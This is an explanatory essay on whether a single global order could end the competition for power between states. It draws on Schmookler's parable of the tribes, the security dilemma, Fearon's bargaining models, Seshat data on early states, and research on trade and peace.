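# Could a single global order end the competition for power between societies?

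## What is the competition for power, and why might a single global order end it?

No authority stands above the world's roughly two hundred states. When two of them quarrel, no court can compel them to settle, and no police force comes if one invades the other. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning only that there is no common authority. States under anarchy still trade, sign treaties and often live at peace for generations. Cities, kingdoms and tribes lived under the same condition long before modern states existed. A polity is any self-governing political unit, from a tribe to an empire.

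Under anarchy, with no authority above them, polities tend to compete for power, meaning the ability to impose their will on others against resistance. Each polity has a reason to build up its strength because a neighbour might attack or outgrow it, and doing so gives its neighbours the same reason. People have long hoped to end this competition through a single global order, meaning any arrangement, whatever its legal form, that can stop every polity from using or preparing decisive force against the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces the idea of an authority above all polities from ancient Chinese, Indian and Graeco-Roman thought through Dante, who wanted one emperor over all kings, to the League of Nations and the United Nations, founded after the two world wars. Critics reply that such an authority is unachievable or unnecessary, or that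 it would become a tyranny with nobody outside to resist it.

### The parable of the tribes

Andrew Bard Schmookler, an American author and political commentator, published a theory of this competition as a book in 1984. *The Parable of the Tribes* (Schmookler, 2013) reprints what he considered perhaps its most crucial passage. The argument begins before that passage, with farming. Animals and hunter-gatherer bands compete too, but the food supply keeps their groups small. Agriculture removed that limit, so a farming society could keep adding people and territory under one organisation. Since human numbers tend to grow and land does not, expanding societies were bound to run into each other. Each then had to choose between going hungry and committing aggression against its neighbours, and with no higher authority to forbid aggression, some would choose it. Schmookler therefore saw the war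 of all against all as a by-product of civilisation and thought it a mistake to call it the state of nature.

Suppose several tribes live within reach of one another and all but one want peace. The ambitious tribe attacks a neighbour, kills its people and takes the land. It conquers a second tribe but lets the people live, and reorganises their life to serve the conqueror. A third tribe flees to some poor and remote place, and the empire takes over its old home. A fourth stays and resists, but to succeed it must copy whatever made the aggressor strong, perhaps its weapons or its tighter chain of command. The four outcomes are destruction, absorption, withdrawal and imitation. After any of them, more of the region lives in the aggressor's way than before.

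Peace requires every tribe's consent, so a single tribe can force the rest to compete for power. As Schmookler puts it, "anyone can impose upon all the necessity for power".

The four outcomes overlap. Withdrawal mostly delays the threat, since a growing empire eventually finds a use for poor and remote places too. Absorption can be shallow, as when a new ruler collects the old tribute and leaves the villages alone. Schmookler expected absorption to go deep where the conqueror had a much more productive system to install. His example is British Ceylon, where planters cleared the hill forests for estates and brought in Tamil labourers from India to work them. Imitation can begin before anyone attacks, as when Japan industrialised in the nineteenth century after watching European powers take control of much of Asia.

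Schmookler distinguished the struggle for power from the selection for power. The struggle is the fighting and arming. Selection is its long-run effect, in which ways of life that build power spread because other societies disappear or have to imitate them. Selection can be slow, and it can act on people who care little about power. He compared it to the moths of industrial Britain, which turned dark over generations because birds ate the pale ones on sooty surfaces, although darkness never became the purpose of a moth's life. He also admitted that several things slow the process, such as conquered peoples clinging to their customs and conquerors finding it easier to rule when they tolerate those customs. How strongly history supports his account of selection is disputed.

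The parable's logic has a gap. The peaceful tribes might band together, and several of them could be stronger than the aggressor without any one of them becoming warlike on its own. Schmookler would probably answer that a standing alliance is itself a larger and more organised power. A better reply is that each ally has to trust the others to turn up, and a good deal of later theory examines why trust is scarce under anarchy.

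### Why one exception is enough

Some arithmetic shows how demanding unanimous peace is. Suppose each society chooses peace with probability 0.95 and that their choices are independent. The chance that all of them choose peace is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each society:

| Number of societies | Chance that all choose peace |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 10 | about 60% |
| 100 | about 0.6% |

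For a hundred societies to have a 90% chance of all choosing peace, each would have to choose it with a probability of about 0.999. Repeating the choice over time lowers the chance as adding societies does. If ten societies choose once in each of ten generations, all hundred choices must be peaceful, and at the original probability the chance of that is again 0.6%.

The figures depend heavily on the assumption that societies behave independently. But societies watch each other, and a shared religion or a long peace may make many of them peaceful together, which would raise the figures. Fear also spreads between societies, which would lower them. Some exceptions to peace matter little. A small belligerent tribe among large peaceful ones is a nuisance, but the parable depends on an aggressor that is strong as well as ambitious.

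### The security dilemma

Fear can drive the competition even if no tribe is ambitious. In *The Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes listed three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people invade for gain; "diffidence", meaning distrust, which makes them invade for safety; and glory, which makes them fight over slights. He concluded that people live in a condition of war when they lack "a common power to keep them all in awe". His remedy was a government whose visible power and punishments would make people keep their agreements out of fear.

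Hobbes did not apply the remedy to states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that having many sovereigns was less miserable than having many unprotected individuals, because each state still protects its own subjects' work. He also thought leagues between states were lawful and useful for as long as they lasted.

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described a cycle he called the security dilemma. Groups with no protector gather power to escape the power of others, the others feel less safe and do the same, and none ever has enough. In the standard definition, from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), many of the means by which a state tries to increase its own security decrease the security of others. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states often can't protect themselves so harmlessly.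 Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that large could also blockade Germany and seize its colonies. British ministers saw a German fleet as a threat of invasion and often overlooked the threat their own fleet already posed to German trade.

Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma varied. States are much harder to destroy than people, and a state that can survive being cheated can wait and see before it arms. Britain, protected by the sea, took a relaxed view of Continental upheavals after the Napoleonic Wars, while Austria, with strong neighbours on several sides, claimed a right to police the domestic politics of other countries. The dilemma also eases where defence is easier than attack, and where an observer can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Rosato (2026) disagrees in *Competition Under the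 Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. His argument is structural realist, meaning that it derives the behaviour of states from anarchy itself.

The case for a global order depends heavily on whether Jervis or Rosato is right. If Jervis is right, better fortifications and well-designed arms treaties could remove much of the pressure to compete without ending anarchy. Rosato's argument implies that they could not do this for the great powers, which are the states that matter most.

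### A game with two states

A simple game illustrates the trap. Two states each decide whether to arm. If neither arms, each gets 3. If both arm, each gets 2, because both have spent money and neither has gained an advantage. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The table gives the first state's payoffs.

| | Second state restrains | Second state arms |
|---|---|---|
| First state restrains | 3 | 1 |
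| First state arms | 4 | 2 |

If the second state shows restraint, arming gives the first state 4 points and restraint gives it 3. If the second state arms, arming gives the first state 2 points and restraint gives it 1. Arming gives it one point more in either case. The same is true for the second state, so both arm and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had shown restraint. Knowing this in advance or exchanging promises does not help them, because arming still gives each state one point more.

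Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Jervis contrasts it with the Stag Hunt, a game he takes from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Each hunter likes the shared stag best, so they only need confidence that the others will stay. Diplomacy might be enough to stop an arms race that resembles the Stag Hunt, but stopping one that resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma requires changing the payoffs.

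Repetition can sometimes keep the peace without an enforcer. Suppose the two states meet every year, and each shows restraint until the other arms, then arms every year after that. A state that breaks the peace gains 1 that year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). If each year counts for a fraction w of the year before it, the later losses add up to w/(1 − w), which is more than 1 whenever w is above one half. So the peace can hold if both states care enough about the future.

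This solution works only if the victim of a betrayal survives to retaliate. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the problem with two gunslingers and no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight it out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However much they care about the future, the threat of retaliation doesn't deter them, because a dead man can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that states often face the problem in such a pure form.

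If an enforcer has probability d of catching a state that arms, and imposes a penalty F when it does, arming still brings the extra point but also an average penalty of d × F, so restraint is the better choice whenever d × F is greater than 1. The penalty has to exceed 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 10 if they catch one in ten. Better verification and harsher punishment can therefore substitute for each other, up to a point.

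The enforcer must be stronger than any single member, because it cannot punish a state that would win the resulting fight. It must even be stronger than a member that has been arming in secret for some time, since that is the member it will have to deal with. The enforcer could be a separate body with its own forces, or all the other members acting together, provided they do act. Either way, ending the fear of irresistible power requires a power that no member can resist, which is why most critics worry first about tyranny.

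### The commitment problem

The usual explanation of war is that it happens under anarchy because nothing prevents it. Fearon considers this incomplete because war is destructive, and the explanation doesn't show why states fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. The first state can expect 0.5 from war and the second 0.3, so any division that gives the first state between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both of them.

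Fearon found two good explanations for why states may fight even when a bargain would benefit them all. First, states have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to bluff about it, so they may fail to find the bargain. Second, they may find it but be unable to rely on it, because at least one side would have a reason to break it later and nobody can make that side keep it. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon also considered stakes that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but thought them a weaker explanation. Powell (2006) later argued that these cases are also commitment problems.

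A large advantage in striking first is one source of the problem. Suppose the first of the same two states wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks, but only 0.45 if it waits for the other to attack. It will now keep the peace only if it gets a share of at least 0.65, and the second state will keep the peace only if the first takes no more than 0.55. No division satisfies both, even though many would be better for both than war.

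Shifts in power are probably the more important source, and a numerical example illustrates Fearon's model of them. Suppose the disputed prize is worth 1 every year, each year counts for 0.9 of the one before, and war reduces the declining state's payoff by 1. All future years of the prize are then worth 10 today. The rising state would win a war this year with probability 0.3, but from next year onwards with probability 0.7. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 7 minus 1, which is 6. If it keeps the peace, the most the rising state can give it this year is the entire prize, worth 1. From next year the rising state will demand 0.8 of the prize annually, the most the declining state will concede rather than fight. The remaining 0.2 a year is worth 1.8 today, so peace is worth at most 2.8 to the declining state, compared with 6 for fighting now.

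Both states know that a permanent split of 0.35 to the rising state and 0.65 to the declining one would be better than war. The split would be worth 3.5 to the rising state and 6.5 to the declining one. War now would bring the rising state less than 3, so it would gladly sign. But both know that next year it will be strong enough to break the agreement, so the declining state attacks. This result is harsher than the parable's because war breaks out even though neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other's motives. In the parable, at least one tribe has to want an empire.

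Fearon's historical example is the Winter War of 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands as leverage for further demands, and the two countries fought a war that both governments would have preferred to avoid. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. It warns of a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

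An authority above the two states could remove the problem by holding the rising state to the permanent split. The other state could then rely on the rising state's promises about the future, even if neither state became any kinder.

### What a common authority would have to be

Any such order would rest on a bargain that Jervis describes. Each state would be willing to give up its ability to betray the others if they lost theirs too, but would be foolish to give it up otherwise. Schmookler asked whether the world had come any closer to that bargain. In an epilogue written in 1982, he observed that for most of history, a region that settled its own quarrels could still be invaded from elsewhere. He thought a complete solution was now conceivable for the first time because every society was in contact with every other.

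Schmookler did not infer that a single global order was likely. He warned that dependence on others can motivate conflict as easily as cooperation, and that the world still had more than a hundred sovereign states. He saw more promise in the dominance of the United States and the Soviet Union, because good choices by those two alone would have achieved a great deal, though not everything. With the probabilities used above, the chance that every state chooses well is 0.6% for a hundred states and 90% for two. The two powers missed the chance, and Schmookler put the larger share of the blame on the Soviet side. The advantage of having only two dominant powers would in any case last only until a third appeared.

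In an afterword to a later edition, he wrote that success would mean Kuwaitis or Bosnians could be weaker than their neighbours and just as safe. That would end the selection for power as well as the fighting, since societies would no longer lose their way of life because they were weak.

Several quite different arrangements might aim at this.

- In a hegemony one state is strong enough to set the rules, and the others remain formally independent. Schmookler rejected an American peace of this kind as another version of the old game.
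- A confederation is a union whose members keep their sovereignty and their armies and can usually leave. Kant's "pacific federation" belongs here in spite of its name, because he did not want it to acquire the powers of a state.
- A federation has a central government that acts directly on citizens, while the member governments keep guaranteed powers, as in the United States.
- A world state is a global authority with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It could be a federation or a centralised empire.
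- A singleton is any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

The last term, "singleton", is by far the broadest of the five and comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a sufficiently powerful and friendly machine would qualify. So would a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else, even with no government. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

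According to Bostrom, these cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, and the first he lists is dangerous arms races. An agency can meet the definition whether it is good or bad. Today, a state that ruins itself may be overtaken by rivals or learn from their example, and some of its people can leave. If a singleton went bad, none of these correctives would be available unless it had deliberately preserved a variety of societies within itself.

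## Does rivalry really force societies to build power?

If Schmookler is right, large and tightly governed societies should have appeared where military competition was fiercest, and soon after it became fierce. Most archaeologists, historians and modellers who have looked for this pattern find that war helped to build large societies, but only where other conditions held, and that many of those societies soon fell apart.

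### Conquest among people who could not leave

The American anthropologist Robert Carneiro gave the best-known account of how war made the first states. In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), he argued that no village gives up its independence willingly, so states must have come from force. By a state he meant an independent unit of many communities whose central government can collect taxes, draft people for work or war, and enforce laws. War alone could not explain why states formed, because people fought in many places where none arose. Carneiro thought states arose where the losers could not leave.

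Carneiro compared the Amazon basin with the coast of Peru. Amazonian villages fought over revenge, women and prestige, and usually stood at least ten miles apart. A beaten village could move elsewhere in the forest and grow the same crops, so war scattered people and kept them independent. On the Peruvian coast, farmers lived in short, narrow valleys enclosed by mountains, sea and desert. Once their villages had filled the good land, they fought over it, and the losers had nowhere to go. A beaten village that kept its fields had to pay tribute for them. In this way, villages merged into chiefdoms, and chiefdoms into kingdoms. In the parable's terms, his theory explains when withdrawal stops being an option.

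Stocker and Xiao (2019), in *Early State Formation*, reject Carneiro's theory completely. They point out that the mountains around the Valley of Mexico did not stop the Aztecs from migrating in or sending armies as far as Guatemala. They also object that Carneiro named no sites for the early states of Mexico and China. They think early states grew near river mouths, where fish and other wild food could support a large population, and that war mattered later, when hungrier people raided the stores. Their point about mountains is weaker than it looks, because an army can cross a range even if a defeated village could not farm profitably on the other side, and Carneiro's theory requires only that leaving was difficult.

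Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev raise a more damaging objection in a 2016 article that Stocker and Xiao quote. Independent villages seem rarely to have fought to conquer, so wars of conquest may be a result of chiefdoms and states, not their cause. Carneiro later suggested that villages in crowded areas formed alliances against attack. In that account, competition is still the driving force, but the first larger units could form when villages united to defend themselves.

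The highlands of New Guinea are also hard to reconcile with the claim that rivalry forces societies to build power. Farmers there lived in crowded mountain valleys, fought often and sometimes drove their neighbours off the land, yet no state arose before colonial rule. One common explanation is that sweet potatoes and taro, unlike grain, are hard to store and therefore hard for a ruler to tax.

### The Seshat study

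Comparing two regions, such as Peru and the Amazon, cannot settle whether rivalry forces societies to build power, since they differ in too many other ways. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) used data on 373 societies in 35 areas of the world between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE, taken from Seshat, a databank of past societies. For each century, the team gave each society separate scores for its scale (population, territory and largest settlement), its levels of hierarchy, and the specialisation of its government, such as whether it had full-time officials and courts.

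They then tested 17 possible causes taken from rival theories, including farm yields, irrigation, trade, class divisions, belief in punishing gods, human sacrifice and war. They fitted every combination, more than 100,000 in all, with a penalty for each extra term. War and agriculture were the best predictors, and the strongest single predictor was the arrival of iron weapons and cavalry. For all three scores, an association that strong would turn up in less than one in a million samples if it had no real effect. The variety of a society's weapons and armour also affected hierarchy and government, but its effect on scale was not statistically significant. The causes proposed by the other theories were poor predictors, and there was no sign that growing grain instead of root crops made societies more complex.

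The scale score is logarithmic, so one extra point means a tenfold increase in size. The team's fitted equation gives these effects over a single century:

| Change in a society's situation | Added to next century's score | Size multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Iron weapons and cavalry both arrive | 0.32 | about 2.1 |
| Farms yield one more ton per hectare | 0.10 | about 1.26 |
| Farming is 1,000 years older | 0.02 | about 1.05 |

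Most of one century's gain carries over to the next, so the effect builds up before it levels off. In each major region of Eurasia, empires larger than any before them, the largest over 3 million square kilometres, arose three or four centuries after cavalry appeared. The best models explain about 90% of the variation in the scores, but much of that only reflects the tendency of a society that is large in one century to be large in the next. Without information about the previous century, they explain between 58% and 71%.

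The argument for causation rests on timing. Turchin and colleagues used conditions in one century to predict scores in the next, after allowing for each society's starting point. A separate analysis found that a society's size and government did not predict its later military technology. The clearest example is cavalry, which stateless herders invented on the steppe north of the Black Sea. It spread outwards from there, so large empires cannot have caused it. On a smaller scale, Hawaii was divided among several chiefdoms when Captain Cook's expedition arrived in 1778, and soon after Western weapons became available, one ruler used them to unite the islands.

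The timing does not rule out a third factor that spread along the same routes. Iron, which also improved farm tools, spread so closely with cavalry that the team could not separate their effects, and they call their causal interpretation provisional. The result is also consistent with selection for power but does not show that it happened, because the scores measure how large societies became but not what happened to their neighbours. A ruler might, for example, have used cavalry mainly to control his own subjects.

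### What a databank can and cannot establish

Such a test requires turning chronicles and excavations into numbers, and war was especially hard to code. The Seshat project defined 17 direct measures of how severe wars were but found too many gaps in the data to use them. It relied instead on 46 kinds of military equipment and fortification, reasoning that people build expensive defences when their neighbours threaten them. Where good information on severity exists, the correlation between the two measures is above 0.9.

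The coders entered a 1 if there was evidence that a society used a weapon and a 0 if there was none. Societies that left more records, or that archaeologists have excavated more thoroughly, therefore tend to score higher. Large literate states leave more records, so this could exaggerate the link between weapons and size. This matters less for the result on iron and cavalry, which relies on separate data about when each reached a region.

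A similar choice led to the retraction of an earlier Seshat paper. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, recount that a 2019 article in *Nature* reported that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. Critics found that most of the relevant data were missing and that the team had recoded the gaps as evidence that such belief was absent. Using only the observed data reversed the result, and the article was retracted in 2021. The 2022 study treated gaps in its predictors more carefully. It filled them many times with plausible values so that the results reflected the uncertainty, though this works only if the societies with missing data resemble the known ones.

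The studies in this field are also not very independent of each other. Of the 127 works that Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reviewed, 30% engage with the Seshat databank and Turchin wrote or co-wrote 35%, so papers that agree may share a databank and a lead author.

Still, a databank can show whether a supposed cause came before or after its effect, which is enough to cast doubt on several theories. It provides much weaker evidence about motives. The remains of a wall are evidence that someone feared attack, but they can't show whether the neighbours wanted conquest, plunder or revenge.

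### Simulating the empires of the Old World

Another way to test the theory is to simulate it on a computer and compare the empires that appear with those in history. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) divided Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 kilometres wide. Each farming square began as an independent polity. Squares could acquire institutions that help strangers to cooperate, such as a professional bureaucracy, but these took resources to maintain, so squares lost them far more easily than they gained them.

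War could reverse this. A polity's power grew with its size and with its average number of such institutions. An attacker's chance of victory was its power minus the defender's, divided by the sum of the two, so an attacker with power 30 beat a defender with power 10 half the time, and a weaker attacker always failed. A successful attacker annexed a square and sometimes replaced the institutions there with its own. Replacement was more likely if the attacker had advanced military technology, which spread outwards from the steppe, and less likely in mountains. Polities could also break up, and large ones with few shared institutions did so most often.

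To compare this with history, the team used atlases to map every polity larger than about 100,000 square kilometres in each century from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. They then calculated how often each of 2,647 farming squares had belonged to such a polity in each of three 1,000-year eras, which gave 7,941 numbers to match. The average of 20 runs explained 65% of the variation overall, and 56%, 65% and 47% in the successive eras. The overall figure fell to 16% without the effect of military technology, 17% when the technology started in random places, and 48% without the effect of mountains.

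The team chose settings that fitted the map well, which makes the model look more accurate, although a broad range of other settings still explained about half the variation. Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World*, rebuilt the simulation and got a similar fit. Their version reproduced the regions where empires were common, but not any particular empire. In the area Rome once ruled, tiny polities usually far outnumbered large ones, because every polity had at least a 5% chance of dissolving every two years.

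Madge and colleagues also tried making the polities more effective aggressors by having them prefer to attack weak neighbours. The model's fit then fell to 22%, 39% and 26% in the three eras. Large states quickly spread everywhere, including parts of Africa where few arose in reality, and it no longer mattered where military technology began. This is a difficulty for the parable, since efficient aggressors produce too many empires too soon. Real rulers may have been less calculating in choosing their wars, or something missing from the simulation may have slowed expansion.

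Internal breakdown is one possible mechanism. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett 2022) models states that all have the same ability to govern. Each grows until it can no longer supply its army at the frontier. Its warrior class keeps growing, competes for a fixed pool of wealth, and eventually splits the state in a civil war. If one half is based nearer the old frontier, it can conquer land that the parent state could not reach. An earlier version of this model explained 60% of the variation in where large states stood, although no state in it won by having better institutions. The 2013 simulation explained a similar share, 65%, so a good match to the map cannot by itself identify the mechanism.

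Military competition was still needed to explain the giant empires that appeared after 600 BCE, such as Persia, Rome and Han China. Bennett's earlier model could not produce them, but the 2022 version did once it included growing pressure from mounted nomads, which forced the farming states to organise their armies better.

### Why large polities kept collapsing

Competing societies do not grow steadily larger in the simulation that Gavrilets, Anderson and Turchin (2010) describe in *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, although Schmookler's account might suggest they would. The simulation has between 37 and 91 villages. Every year each chief decides whether to attack his weakest neighbour, and each village directly under him decides whether to rebel. Villages pay tribute to the chiefs above them, and when a paramount chief dies, some villages become independent without a fight.

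Large polities formed within a century and then kept collapsing for the rest of the thousand simulated years. Even the ten most notable chiefdoms in a run lasted less than 70 years on average. The archaeological record is roughly similar in what is now northern Georgia in the United States, where as many as 47 chiefdoms rose and fell at 27 places between 1000 and 1500 CE. Many sites there show a single period of use of a century or less.

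How long the simulated polities lasted depended most on how long chiefs stayed in power and how reliably the stronger side won. The effect of chiefs' time in power points to the value of an accepted rule of succession. When a polity twice as strong as its rival won two conflicts for every one it lost, no polity ever united all the villages. When it won four for every one, a single polity sometimes did. That polity had no outside enemy left, but rebellion could still break it up.

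So competition pushes polities to grow but does little to keep them together afterwards. War can also shrink societies. The Complexity Science Hub news report *Was warfare responsible for the fall of small-scale societies?* describes research that attributes the population crashes of early farmers in Europe largely to violence and social breakdown. Over the very long run, though, growth has prevailed. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that losses of scale and complexity happen but appear to be less common than gains.

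### Do states still die?

All of this evidence stops in 1900 or earlier, and the penalty for weakness has changed a great deal since then. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, in *State Death* (2007), counted a state as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. By that test, 66 of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000 died, 50 of them violently. States between two rivals were especially likely to die, as Korea did in 1905, when Japan made it a protectorate and took over its foreign policy. In such cases, rivalry destroyed a state because of its position, regardless of its way of life.

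Since 1945, states have almost never been destroyed by force. South Vietnam was an exception in 1975, but Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990 lasted only about seven months. The United Nations grew from 51 founding members to 193. Somalia had no functioning central government for most of the 1990s, yet no neighbour annexed it. Under the selection for power that Schmookler describes, such a weak state would have fared much worse.

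The counts also depend on which polities are classed as states. The standard list used in research on war included a state before 1920 only if Britain and France had sent it diplomats. Researchers, Fazal among them, have amended the list, but many African and Asian polities that colonial armies destroyed never appeared on it. The counts therefore probably understate how many states were destroyed in the nineteenth century.

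Wars also move borders less often now. In *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), the political scientist Mark Zacher found that about 80% of territorial wars before 1945 transferred land, compared with about 30% afterwards. He credited a growing international norm against taking territory by force. But Dan Altman's 2020 study of conquest since 1945 found that while attempts to conquer whole states became rare, attempts to seize parts of them remained common. States increasingly grabbed small areas, often uninhabited, and gambled that the owner would not go to war over them. A norm against conquest ought to protect an empty reef as much as a populated province, so the pattern Altman found suggests that fear of war accounts for much of states' restraint.

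Other factors may also help explain why conquest has become less common, though any of them could weaken. A war between great powers could be suicidal because of nuclear weapons, and nationalism makes a conquered population hard to control. American power has also protected many borders since 1945, including Kuwait's, which a US-led coalition restored in 1991 after Iraq invaded.

The world has not become peaceful either. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, the most in any year since its series began in 1946. A conflict is counted if it causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year, and eleven of the 61 were wars, with at least 1,000. The conflicts took place in 36 countries, and most were between a government and rebels, so the total is weak evidence about whether states are conquering each other.

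### Ukraine and the arms races that continue

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was an attempt at conquest. Russian troops tried to take the capital, and later that year Russia declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions, in addition to Crimea, which it had annexed in 2014. The United Nations General Assembly voted 143 to 5 to reject the annexation of the four regions. Ukraine survived as a state through its own resistance and large supplies of foreign weapons, but by 2025 Russia held about a fifth of its territory. The norm against conquest did not prevent the attack, but it brought Ukraine help, though fear of Russia's nuclear weapons limited what its supporters would do.

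Ukraine had also given up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its soil in the 1990s, when Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Nothing could make Russia keep that promise once it preferred to break it, which is the commitment problem Fearon described.

Other states responded much as the parable's threatened tribes do, even though no state had ceased to exist. Finland and Sweden abandoned their long military non-alignment and joined NATO. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that world military spending reached about 2.7 trillion dollars in 2024, up 9.4% from 2023 after inflation, the steepest rise since at least the end of the Cold War.

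The pressure that eliminates weak societies has therefore weakened much more than the competition for power. One reason is that states are now safe partly because they and their allies are armed, so the rarity of conquest does not show that a government can safely disarm. States can also use power for more than taking territory. The United States, for example, overthrew the governments of Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003 without annexing either country.

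Technology races follow a similar logic, because a rival's breakthrough could shift the balance of power before anyone could respond. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced computer chips to China, shortly after its national security adviser said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Each government worries about what the other could demand once it was far ahead, even though neither expects to be annexed.

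## Can trade and international institutions end the rivalry without a common government?

Some writers hoped that trade would end the competition for power without a common government. Montesquieu argued in 1748 that two nations that trade come to depend on each other, because one needs to buy and the other needs to sell. Others have put more faith in international institutions, where states settle disputes and promise to defend one another. Both proposals require much less of governments than a world state would, because they leave every state sovereign, meaning free to decide its own affairs with no legal superior.

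### Angell's case against conquest

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the English journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable. Wealth in an industrial economy consisted largely of credit and contracts, which a conqueror could destroy but not carry away. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German banks and merchants too, because they did so much business through London. If the army left private property alone, the wealth would stay with its owners, as it had in Alsace after Germany annexed it in 1871. Angell also pointed out that investors paid 96 for a 3% Belgian government bond and only 82 for a German one, so they evidently did not think a large army made a country's wealth safer.

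Four years later Germany invaded Belgium. Angell had said that war would be futile, though critics often mock him for calling it impossible, and he wrote the book because he feared that governments had not noticed its futility. The political scientist Peter Liberman disputed his economics in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), finding that a ruthless enough conqueror could profit from an industrial economy, as Nazi Germany did in occupied western Europe. A government may also fight without expecting a profit. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army and railways, and they would still have worried if they had known that conquering Russia would be unprofitable.

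### Do countries that trade fight less?

Researchers have tested the milder claim that trade makes fighting less likely. *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (Russett, Oneal and Davis, 1998) examines pairs of states between 1950 and 1985 that shared a border or included a major power. The tripod is Kant's three supports for peace, which in modern terms are democracy, trade and international organisations. The paper records whether each pair had a militarised dispute in each year, for a total of 19,752 observations. In a militarised dispute, one state threatens, displays or uses force against the other. Most such disputes never become wars.

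They then estimated how each factor changed the chance of a dispute, after allowing for relative power, alliances, economic growth and shared borders. The table applies their estimates to two neighbouring states that are otherwise average. "More" means one standard deviation above the average, a typical difference between pairs.

| Two neighbouring states | Chance of a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
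| Average in every respect | 9.3% |
| More shared membership of international organisations | 7.2% |
| More trade, relative to the size of the less dependent economy | 6.5% |
| Both fully democratic | 6.1% |
| One fully democratic, the other fully autocratic | 13.9% |
| Both democratic, with more and faster-growing trade and more shared organisations | 2.6% |

The estimate for the level of trade was less certain than the others. If trade had no effect, an association at least that strong would still appear about 9% of the time.

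Countries may also trade more because they are at peace. To separate cause from effect, *Causes of Peace*, by Oneal, Russett and Berbaum, followed trade and disputes year by year between 1885 and 1992. It concluded that trade does reduce disputes, especially those in which soldiers die. To find trade that politics had not caused, *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*, by Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), used the fall in air freight prices from the 1960s, which helped some pairs of countries far more than others. Lithuania is 14,000 kilometres from Iraq by sea and less than 3,000 by air, while Germany and Norway already had a short sea route. According to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, a summary that one of the study's authors co-wrote for CSIS, a Washington think tank, doubling the trade between two countries cuts their chance of military conflict by about 30%.

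That method assumes that cheaper flights affected peace only through trade. Aircraft also carry diplomats, students and soldiers, who may account for some of the effect. Still, studies using quite different methods now agree that two countries that trade more with each other fight less.

### Why trade with everyone else may matter

Trade with the rest of the world may make war between neighbours more likely. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) builds on Fearon's point that private information can prevent a settlement. Suppose two neighbours dispute a province worth 1, and the second will offer at most half of it. The first privately knows that it would win a war with probability 0.68. It would lose 0.1 by fighting, so it expects 0.58 from war and refuses the offer. If war would also end its trade with the neighbour, worth another 0.1, it expects 0.48 and accepts. But if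 it could replace half of that trade by dealing with other countries, it expects 0.53 and fights.

So a country that can easily buy and sell elsewhere has less to lose from fighting any single partner. Martin and colleagues looked for this pattern in military conflicts between 1950 and 2000, and used their estimates to ask what would have happened in 2000 if trade had still been at its 1970 level. The effects were large only for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart:

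| Trade levels assumed | Chance of a military conflict in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Actual trade in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other back at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with all other countries back at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both back at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Thirty years of growing trade made conflict between close neighbours about a fifth more likely, raising the probability from 3.67% to 4.46%, even though their trade with each other had grown faster than their trade with others. The evidence that two countries' trade with each other reduces conflict between them is weaker than the evidence that their trade with others increases it. When the team compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, the first effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the second remained. The team attributes this to poor trade records for countries in conflict. Their model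 also suggests that trade with many partners makes the largest wars less likely, since a world war would cut a country off from all of them at once.

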